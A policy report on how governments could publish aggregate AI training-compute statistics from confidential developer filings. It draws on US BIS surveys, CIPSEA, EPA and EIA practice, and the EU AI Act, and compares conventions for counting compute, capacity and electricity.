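# Publishing aggregate statistics on AI compute from confidential company reports: what energy, emissions and census statistics show

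## Training compute, confidential filings and published totals

Governments collect much information that companies would not publish themselves. US firms report fuel stocks to the Energy Information Administration, mine output to the Geological Survey and sales to the Census Bureau. The agencies keep much of each firm's filing confidential. They use the filings to publish totals and tables designed so that nobody can work out a single firm's figure.

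Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the largest current scale, now publish little about the computing power used to train them. Most public figures are outside estimates. A government that held the true figures might be able to publish industry totals without revealing any one company's figures, much as governments do for oil refiners and cement plants.

### Training compute

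A developer trains an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication.

For most language models, total training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, explains the six in its methods page *Estimation*. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or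 about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a little over a third of the 10^26 FLOP that several US measures use as a reporting threshold.

Training compute is the total number of operations used in a training run, so it is fixed once the run ends. It differs from computing capacity, which is how fast a firm's chips can work. Capacity is often expressed in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training compute also covers only part of what a developer does with its chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

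Researchers follow training compute because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on ability tests, and because lawmakers have written it into rules. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes it as a useful proxy for capability, but the proxy is rough. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for reporting large-scale compute use to regulators, acknowledges that compute tracks risk well for general-purpose frontier systems but not necessarily for some narrow abilities.

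### What developers publish, and what outsiders estimate

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what companies reveal. It scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information. Only IBM and the business-software company Writer published the compute used in their flagship model's final training run. The developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, earned none of the nine points available for compute.

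The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare because the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and tightened others. A clearer sign of less disclosure is that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. Parameter count and dataset size are the two inputs to the six-times rule. Training duration is an input to the main alternative, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. This second method is easy to apply when the chip-days are published. Epoch AI used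 it for ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. Training took 2,500 chip-days on V100 chips, which at a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30 percent utilization gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

When nobody has published a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to training compute for models whose compute is known, then reads the model's compute off that curve. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one of them, DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

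The same page lists 33 models, up to mid-2025, that Epoch AI believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. Nine are labelled "high-precision", none of which comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ten are labelled "speculative", and eight of those have no figure. Epoch AI names a further 22 models that it thinks fell below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they reached it.

How much does this matter? Epoch AI's database grades its estimates, and the 90 percent ranges for the three grades run to a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training runs at four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, an error of a factor of 3 is worth about nine months of growth, and an error of a factor of 31 more than two years. The article also concedes that there is "limited data for closed frontier models beyond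 early 2025". So the most quoted growth rate in the field has little under it for the most recent stretch, which is the stretch people most want to know about. (The institute also estimates the computing capacity of five developers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with wide ranges for some of them.)

### How a published table can expose a firm

Suppose four developers, called respondents, each report a year's training compute to a statistical agency. The figures are invented and are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

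| Respondent | Data centers | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | owns | 40 |
| Firm B | owns | 25 |
| Firm C | owns | 20 |
| Firm D | rents | 15 |

The agency keeps that table to itself and publishes this one:

| | Firms | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that own their data centers | 3 | 85 |
| Developers that rent | 1 | 15 |
| All developers | 4 | 100 |

Each published number is a cell. The table doesn't name any firms, but it still reveals Firm D's figure. Only one developer rents, and everyone in the industry knows which one, so the 15 must be Firm D's. Statisticians call it a disclosure when a published figure lets someone learn, or closely estimate, one respondent's own figure.

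Leaving the renters' compute blank doesn't hide it either, because a reader can subtract 85 from 100 to recover the 15. Here the disclosure comes from combining cells that might each look harmless alone.

Respondents can infer more from a published total than outsiders can, because each can subtract its own figure. If Firm C had used 1 unit instead of 20, the cell for owners would show 66. Firm B, the second-largest user, could subtract its own 25 and estimate the use of Firm A, the largest, at 41. That is within 2.5 percent of the true figure of 40, even though the cell combines three firms' data.

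If the agency published only the total of 100, an outsider would need other information to work out each firm's share. Firm B could subtract its own use and find that the other three used 75 in total, which it might not have known already.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

There appears to be no explicit proposal for a regular public series on AI compute built from developers' confidential filings, with rules to protect each filer. Several proposals would give governments compute figures without creating such a series. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends a registry in which developers report the FLOP used to train each model, including later retraining and fine-tuning. The US Commerce Department also proposed a reporting rule in 2024. Some literature on cloud computing suggests that governments could follow trends using aggregated, anonymized usage records from cloud providers. The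 precedent of business statistics applies to AI compute by analogy, and the analogy may not hold in places, most obviously because there are so few firms.

Two existing practices are similar. California's SB 53 (text reproduced by Counsel Stack), a law on frontier developers, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. It also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about such incidents, beginning in 2027. The law uses the familiar combination of confidential filings and a public summary, but for incidents rather than compute.

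China already publishes a national total. Its industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The ministry also counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Three months earlier the total was 1,882 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), so capacity grew by 16 percent in a quarter.

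This figure measures capacity, not training compute. South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the official total with the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers. Part of the gap arises because the Chinese figure counts simpler, lower-precision calculations, which chips perform much faster. The quarterly growth rate is still reliable despite this difference as long as the ministry keeps its counting rules fixed, but comparisons with another country's total are not.

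### What the public would gain

The first benefit of publishing totals would be a growth rate based on company records. If an agency published a total of 100 units one year and 430 the next, readers would know that training compute had grown 4.3 times without having to guess at parameter counts. Epoch AI's trend follows the largest single run, which could diverge from the total if developers began training many medium-sized models. Even so, a series of totals would rule out some current claims that scaling is speeding up or stalling.

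A published total would also let outside researchers check their estimates. Epoch AI can test its benchmark method only on models whose compute is known, and those come disproportionately from developers that publish. If its estimates for the whole industry summed to 60 when the official total was 100, the method would be underestimating compute for the undisclosed models, however accurate it was for the others. A total cannot show which estimates are wrong, and errors in opposite directions would cancel out, but it would reveal a consistent bias.

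Legislators who set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP would want to know how many models exceed it. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 released models above it by the end of 2028. It warned that governments that underestimate the number may build too little capacity to enforce their rules, or burden more companies than they intended. These forecasts cover publicly known models. A developer's confidential report could also include models it trained but never released, which outside databases cannot count.

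Official figures would also have a gap if only developers above a compute threshold had to file, because the totals would leave out models trained with less compute. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the technology-policy think tank ITIF agreed that data from the proposed US filings would help the government understand the industry. But it objected that compute thresholds are a poor guide to risk, can miss strong models that use less compute, and could heavily burden open-source projects.

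### What firms and governments fear

Developers worry about competition. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies making large investments in compute may see it as a "core competitive differentiator" and deliberately withhold information about it. Rivals would learn from a jump in one firm's training compute that a larger model is coming, and roughly how large. From a flat year, they might infer that the firm was short of chips or had moved its effort elsewhere. Epoch AI points out that most research spending goes on finding out what works. A competitor that learns this from the leader could therefore copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

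Companies are selective about what they keep secret, though. OpenAI, which scored nothing on the index's compute questions, has published the total electrical power of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Rivals also track one another. An internal OpenAI memo, cited by Epoch AI, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Well-informed competitors would therefore learn less from a published industry total than the public would, but they are also best equipped to subtract what they already know and work out the remainder.

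Governments have a different worry, that a national total would show an adversary how much computing power the country can use. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) raised a version of this concern. It observed that companies would have to weigh openness against commercial secrecy, that government laboratories would have to weigh it against security, and that it was unclear who should have access to reports on compute. It stopped short of calling for comprehensive reporting by everyone. China's ministry evidently considers a capacity total safe to announce, or worth announcing anyway. Training compute is probably more sensitive than capacity, because outsiders can see large data centers being built but cannot see what runs inside them. The Stanford report says that its comparison of US and Chinese training compute "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years, because US developers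 have not reported their figures. A US total would help everyone, including Beijing, to settle that comparison.

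## Which filings exist and what the law lets a government publish

The US government has collected confidential information from AI developers about their largest models at least once, in early 2024. It did so under a Korean War-era law that still controls what officials may do with the information.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and studies industries that matter for defense, handled the reporting. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such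 models or planning to. BIS does not appear to have published any results.

In September 2024 BIS proposed making the survey a standing requirement (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to email BIS every quarter if it was doing either of two things, or planned to within six months: carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or building or acquiring a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so the cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 30 percent of its peak speed, a cluster at that threshold would need about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations.

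After receiving the email, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover training activities and their security, who held the model weights (the trained parameters) and how they protected them, the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and other matters of safety or national security. That list did not include the number of operations in a training run. BIS could have asked for it, because the list was a minimum, but otherwise it would have learned only that a run had crossed 10^26 operations. The executive order was more specific about clusters, requiring owners to report the location and total computing power of each one. The collection would therefore have produced a count of very large runs and probably some figures for capacity, but no figures for training compute unless BIS had added the question.

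BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, a strangely wide range given that it had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. It may have been deliberately vague, since a precise count would have come from confidential answers. When BIS stated that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold, it cited Epoch AI's public tracking rather than anything the companies had told it. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 filed.

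President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls it "now-repealed". BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, so no developer is required to file quarterly.

The repeal removed the instruction to collect this information but not the power to do so, which comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President demand information from any person for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The power lasts while the Act is in force and for two years afterward. BIS was running surveys under it long before anyone thought of including AI developers, and it could send them another without a new statute.

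The general survey regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces for respondents, would suit this purpose fairly well. A developer could not refuse to answer by citing a confidential contract with a cloud provider, because the duty to respond overrides private nondisclosure agreements. It also could not give a rough total if BIS had asked for figures on each run. However, BIS may exempt companies with no physical presence in the United States, which would cover many Chinese developers, and companies less than a year old, which can include well-funded AI laboratories. The maximum fine for willfully refusing is $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The threat of up to a year in prison, or of a subpoena and a contempt ruling, is a stronger deterrent.

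### Does section 705(d) cover totals?

Once BIS has the answers, section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential, or that the company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

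The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) describes how the agency applies it. BIS deems every survey answer confidential, whether or not the company asks. The President has delegated the power to lift this protection to the Secretary of Commerce, who has passed it to the Under Secretary in charge of BIS. In principle, that one official could release the developers' figures by making the required finding.

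The finding would be awkward to make for a statistical table. The Under Secretary would have to conclude that withholding a national compute total harms the national defense, when the usual security worry is that publishing it would help an adversary. The Under Secretary would presumably have to make the finding again for each new release.

A regular series would have a stronger legal basis if section 705(d) did not cover totals. The section protects information "obtained" from companies, and arguably a total is not obtained from them because BIS calculates it. The counterargument is that a total calculated from a handful of answers reveals much of what those companies supplied. Neither the statute nor the survey regulations mention aggregates, so the text does not settle whether the section covers them.

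A neighboring regulation does mention aggregated data. It covers reports on offsets, the side deals that arms exporters make with foreign buyers, which BIS also collects under a different section of the same Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality* bars BIS from disclosing those reports without the firm's permission, but adds that this does not prevent it from using aggregated data in its summary to Congress. A developer's lawyers could argue that the government knows how to write an exception for aggregates and left one out of the survey regulations.

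The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986 and has put most of the results online, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. There it tells companies in the semiconductor surveys that "data will be released only in aggregate form" unless a senior official finds that withholding it would be contrary to national security. On this reading, BIS needs the national-security finding only to release more than aggregates. It gave companies in its space industry survey a similar assurance that it would release only aggregated data. This is the agency's own interpretation of its powers, and a developer could still challenge it, but BIS would be applying to AI an interpretation it has already used for other industries.

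### What BIS has published from other surveys

In January 2022, during the global chip shortage, the Department of Commerce published statistics from companies' answers to a voluntary request. Because the request was voluntary, the release shows little about what section 705(d) permits. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* drew on more than 150 responses to report that the median chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021. Voluntary answers also left gaps in the data. The department said it was still pursuing companies that had not replied or had replied less fully than their peers, and the inventory median covered only 25 chip users, according to Knight, in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*.

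The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) is a much better precedent. Congress had ordered the study and told the department to use section 705. BIS sent the mandatory survey to about 200 organizations in October 2022 and had received 194 responses when collection ended in May 2023. It then published totals in dollars. Companies that design chips, or design and make them, reported $417 billion in annual semiconductor sales, $320 billion from firms headquartered in the United States and $97 billion from firms based elsewhere. Several tables list "Aggregated BIS survey data" among their sources.

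But sales are not very secret. BIS estimated that publicly traded companies account for 95 percent of the world's chip revenue, and its report ranks the 30 largest by name using their published accounts. The respondents' investment plans are a more useful comparison because companies guard them more closely. BIS reported that together the respondents planned more than $200 billion of capital projects in the United States between 2023 and 2032. So the agency has been willing to publish a total of private plans collected under section 705, at least when there were hundreds of respondents.

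Some of its totals rested on far fewer firms. Respondents that assemble and test chips for other companies had a combined revenue of $8 billion. The report's ranking lists Amkor, an American company in that business, at $7.1 billion. If Amkor answered the survey, as seems likely, it accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that total. This did no harm because Amkor's revenue was already public. But if a training compute total had the same makeup, the industry could work out roughly how much compute its largest developer had used.

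The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a second set of aggregates in its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, which deals with older types of chip. BIS also used section 705 for this survey, which covered 97 companies that put chips in their products and 22 that supply them. Of the first group, 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. BIS estimated that such chips made up 2.8 percent of the chips in respondents' products by number and 1.3 percent by value.

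The report also shows that BIS can treat concentration loosely, since it discloses that three large respondents accounted for 80 percent of the estimated use of Chinese-made chips. This helps readers judge the average, but it also helps each of the three estimate the other two's use. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, keeps even the percentages it uses to test for concentration secret, because a rival could use them to learn something about the market leader.

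The BIS report also prints comments from individual respondents with their names removed, including one from a chip supplier that knew of no affordable US foundry with enough capacity for two particular manufacturing processes. Unless those firms gave permission, BIS evidently takes section 705(d) to bar the release only of answers that can be traced to a company. Removing names may be enough to hide a company among 119 respondents, but it often would not be among five or ten AI developers. Neither the survey regulations nor the FAQ page gives a test for when an aggregate is safe to publish.

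### Two confidentiality pledges

Section 705 is one of several legal bases on which an agency can promise confidentiality. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) uses two others on its uranium forms, and its *Supporting Statement for Uranium Data Program* (2025) sets out both pledges in full. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) covers the marketing survey, which has 62 respondents. The two production forms, with 26 and 11 respondents, rely on exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act and on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority.

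| | CIPSEA | Freedom-of-information exemptions and Trade Secrets Act | Section 705(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the government may use one firm's answers | For statistics only | Also for regulation, law enforcement and legal proceedings | The section restricts release, not use |
| Who else may receive them | Agents under the same duty of secrecy, for statistical work | Other federal agencies, congressional committees, courts | The section makes no list |
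| When the agency may release an identifiable answer | With the firm's consent | If the answer does not qualify for an exemption | If withholding it would be contrary to the national defense |

The main difference, shown in the first row, is whether a regulator can use a company's filing against it. If a statistical agency collected training compute under CIPSEA, a regulator could not use a developer's filing to check whether the developer had crossed a 10^26 threshold, or to penalize it for failing to report a run. Developers would therefore have less reason to distort their answers. For enforcement, though, the government would have to collect the figures again, and the two sets might not agree.

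A regulatory collection avoids the duplication but offers weaker confidentiality. EIA protects the answers on its production forms only "to the extent that" they satisfy the criteria for an exemption, so a firm learns how strong the protection is only when somebody requests the data. EIA must also give company-level figures to other federal agencies that request them for official use, so a developer would have to assume that the Justice Department could read whatever it reports.

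CIPSEA's penalties are also heavier. An employee who reveals an identifiable answer faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $250,000, compared with one year and $10,000 under section 705(d). Contractors have the same duty of confidentiality. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) reports that 574 people renewed their training for access to protected data in 2018, of whom 446 worked for contractors. Giving that many people access to a dozen companies' secrets would be a concern, but an AI survey would need only a few.

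An agency can also change its confidentiality pledge. CIPSEA covered all three uranium forms in 2018, but by 2025 EIA had moved the production forms to the weaker protection and was treating each company's production as public. AI developers would want to know whether a new pledge applied to old filings.

Neither pledge forbids publishing totals. Section 705(d) leaves open whether an agency may publish them, but CIPSEA is explicit, because it bars disclosure "in identifiable form" and its purpose is to let agencies produce statistics. EIA still has to check each table before release. CIPSEA would be the clearest legal basis for a series meant only to inform the public, but no agency currently collects data on AI compute under it.

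### Giving firms notice before publishing

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires large emitters and suppliers to file detailed figures under its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. EPA had already classed many of these figures as confidential business information, meaning company data whose release could harm the firm's competitive position. It wanted national totals of some of them, mainly for the emissions inventory that the United States submitted each year under the UN climate treaty.

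The Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2014) gives the legal reasoning for publishing aggregates. Under EPA's regulations, its offices "should consider" ways to release the useful parts of a record while protecting the rest, such as "industry-wide aggregates" and multi-year averages or totals. This gives EPA more legal support than BIS has, but the support is modest because the wording is advisory and appears in a discussion of whether a business might consent to disclosure. EPA relied on the regulation for the general idea that aggregation can protect a firm, then argued that a properly aggregated figure is no longer confidential business information.

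EPA then gave companies several chances to object. It published its proposed tests for whether a total was safe to publish (numerical criteria, some of them secret) and a list of the figures it might release, and asked for comments on both. Its rules did not require this step, but it expected a lot of interest. It asked any company that thought a total would expose its own figure to describe the calculation a rival would make and identify the other data the rival would need.

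After settling the tests, EPA would write to each affected company, with confirmation of receipt, to say which of its figures would go into a total and at what level. The company would then have at least 10 days to go to court before EPA published anything. In later years, EPA would apply the tests to each new set of data. Before adding a new total, it would notify the reporting companies again but would not necessarily hold another public consultation.

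Developers know better than any agency what their rivals already know, so this procedure could help catch cases officials have missed, where a rival could calculate a company's confidential figures from a published total. The drawback is that when only five or six companies contribute to a total, each can plausibly claim that it reveals its own figures. EPA rarely has this problem because thousands of facilities report to it. If one developer persuaded a judge to block the release, the whole series would stop, because a total without that developer would be a different and less useful number.

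### The channels open today

The newest US channel is voluntary, and almost none of it is public. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

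Officials with access to a finished model can test what it can do, but that access doesn't show them how many operations went into training it. The government has not made public whether it also asks developers for that figure. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Even if officials have excellent data, a framework with secret terms is a poor basis for public statistics.

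California, by contrast, has a firm duty to publish but no compute data. The state's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first of SB 53's yearly incident reports as due on January 1, 2027, and shows none filed so far. An incident filing includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and states whether the incident involved a model in internal use. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the yearly report covers only incidents.

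The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so being covered reveals that a company has done so. It does not require companies to report how far they exceed that threshold. The state could copy the law's design for a compute report, but it would first have to create a new reporting duty.

It might also want different exclusions. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or that another law forbids it to release. These exclusions are broad, and the statute has no numerical test for applying them. A developer could call its training compute a trade secret and object to any total that included it. The first report will show how much the office thinks it can publish about a small number of well-known companies.

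Of these channels, only the EU's AI Act clearly calls for the compute figure itself. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must include the training time, the known or estimated energy use, and the computing resources used in training, for which the Act gives the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) as an example. A provider whose model reaches or will reach 10^25 FLOP of training compute must also notify the Commission within two weeks and include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

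The coverage is good but incomplete. These duties apply to models for the EU market, so a model that a developer trains and uses only internally may fall outside them. The Commission gets the technical documentation only on request, so it may not have a full set of figures for any given year.

The Act's confidentiality rule is more flexible than section 705(d). The Commission must respect the confidentiality of what it obtains in a way that protects trade secrets, confidential business information and public security, among other things. The rule does not ban publication outright, and publishing a total that protected every provider's figure would appear to satisfy it. But the Act does not expressly authorize such a total, and a provider might still dispute whether its figure was safe.

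The Commission could have more trouble obtaining the numbers. Under the Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, so a provider could object to a request whose real purpose was to fill in a statistical table. The notifications avoid this problem because providers submit them without a request, and the Commission must in any case publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, subject to the same protection for business secrets. The Commission could use the notifications to count the models that crossed 10^25 FLOP each year. Adding up their training compute would require a precise figure for every model, and a provider can show that a model has passed the threshold without giving one.

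## Choosing what firms report: training runs, computing capacity or electricity

Adding up the figures that providers give the Commission would mean little, even if each figure were precise, unless all the providers had counted the same things. One might include its failed training runs, while another might count only the run that produced the finished model. An agency therefore has to choose a quantity and define it tightly enough that two firms doing the same work would report the same number.

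Firms could report training compute, computing capacity, or the electricity that data centers use. Training compute is closest to what the public and legislators want to know, but it is recorded in the developer's own logs, which outsiders can hardly check. Electricity use is the easiest to check but reveals the least about AI.

| | Training compute | Computing capacity | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
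| What it shows | How much computation went into models | How much a firm could train or serve | How much power data centers use, for any purpose |
| Who could check it | An auditor with access to the firm's logs | Chip sellers and cloud providers | The local utility |
| Existing collection | EU regulators can request it | The EU collects a measure of server capacity | The EU collects it, and the US has proposed to |

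### What counts as training a model

The six-times rule gives the compute for a single training run, but developing most models involves more than that. A developer may start several versions and abandon most of them. It may use a larger "teacher" model to train a smaller one (distillation), or use a model to write synthetic training data. After the main run (pretraining), it fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

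The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a fairly narrow count of training compute in *Measuring Training Compute*. Developers should leave out discarded versions and recomputation, a technique in which chips work out intermediate results twice because storing them would take too much memory. If two models have never trained together, each counts separately. Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5 percent.

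In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object that these rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work. They propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for abandoned versions, teacher models and data preparation. Their main exemptions are for open models and datasets that the developer got free from others, and for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.

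The difference can be large. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips recompute every intermediate result, they repeat the first two of the six operations per parameter and token, which adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that a teacher model with a trillion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Generating text takes only two operations per parameter and token, so this adds 10^25 FLOP. The other entries in the table are invented, and all entries are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

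| Activity | Forum's rules | Casper and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Recomputation to save memory | – | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | 0.1 | – |
| Abandoned versions | – | 1.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | 4.0 |
| Writing synthetic data | – | 1.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 15.4 |

The same model falls below the 10^26 threshold under one convention and well above it under the other. The Forum's guidance doesn't mention teachers or synthetic data, so a developer could dispute whether those two entries count, but its rule on separate models suggests leaving the teacher out. The 2024 BIS proposal applied its threshold to a training run, not to all the compute that went into a model. On a plain reading, BIS would have tested the teacher's run and the student's separately, and neither would have reached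 10^26.

Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of narrow counting, though of dollars rather than compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for the model, which left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that they say V3 learned from. No law had pushed DeepSeek to count narrowly, but a low cost is good publicity. Confidential filing would remove that incentive, since the public would not see the firm's own number, but firms would have another reason to undercount if a filing could trigger regulation.

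Number formats cause less trouble. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and they work faster with fewer bits. The Frontier Model Forum would count every operation equally, whatever the format, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of a model's ability. This makes figures easy to add, but a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could report roughly twice the training compute from the same chips. A jump in the national total might therefore partly reflect the change of format.

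The choice of method can change a reported figure by far more than the 5 percent tolerance. The Forum accepts either a formula based on the model's design or a cruder method based on chip-days, but the chip-days method, as written, leaves out utilization. For chips running at 30 percent of peak speed, it would give more than three times the formula's answer, so two firms could both follow the guidance and report figures that far apart for identical training runs. An agency would have to prescribe one method, or at least require firms to report utilization.

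### Counting a year's work

Both sets of rules were designed to decide whether a single model crosses a threshold, so adding up the figures for many models can give a wrong national total. If the teacher in the example trained three students, the broad rules would count its 4 units once for each student, and the national total would include 12 units for work that took 4. The narrow rules would avoid this but leave out any run that never became a finished model.

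A statistical agency could avoid both problems by asking each firm how many operations its chips performed between January and December, divided among pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and other uses. The teacher model's training would then be counted once, and a failed run would be counted in the year it failed. A run that lasted from November to February would be split between the two years, whereas a count of finished models would put all of it in the second.

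Casper and colleagues recommend itemized reports, mainly so that auditors can check a developer's exemptions and estimates. Itemizing would also protect the series from changes in how developers work. If they moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a count of pretraining alone could stay flat while the industry's use of compute doubled. The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for free resources would also help prevent double counting, because when ten firms build on an open model, only the firm that trained it reports the compute used to train it.

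An itemized filing is more sensitive, because a rival would learn more from the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning than from the total. An agency might therefore collect the items and publish only their sum. Basic research would also remain hard to classify, because a technique developed this year may go into several models or none. But Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute, so a series covering only those runs would miss most of the activity.

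### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is easier to check than operations performed, because chips are physical objects with sellers, buyers and locations. But chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 equals 2.53 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion operations per second, equals about 0.66.

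The number format matters more for computing capacity than for training compute. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the cluster threshold in the 2024 BIS proposal equals about 100,000 H100s if capacity is measured in 16-bit arithmetic and about 50,000 if it is measured in 8-bit. If an agency didn't specify the format, one firm could report twice as much capacity as another with identical hardware.

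It would also have to say whether chips count when a firm buys them or when they start running. Chips can sit in storage or wait for installation, and Epoch AI assumes that this delay typically lasts 1.5 to 6 months. Because the industry is growing so fast, many chips are waiting at any given time. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69 percent of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running.

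It is harder to decide whether the owners or the users of computing capacity should report it. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, while Google, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes the developer formerly called xAI) own most of theirs. A survey of owners would therefore miss two of the largest developers, and a survey of users would depend on what developers know about the chips they rent.

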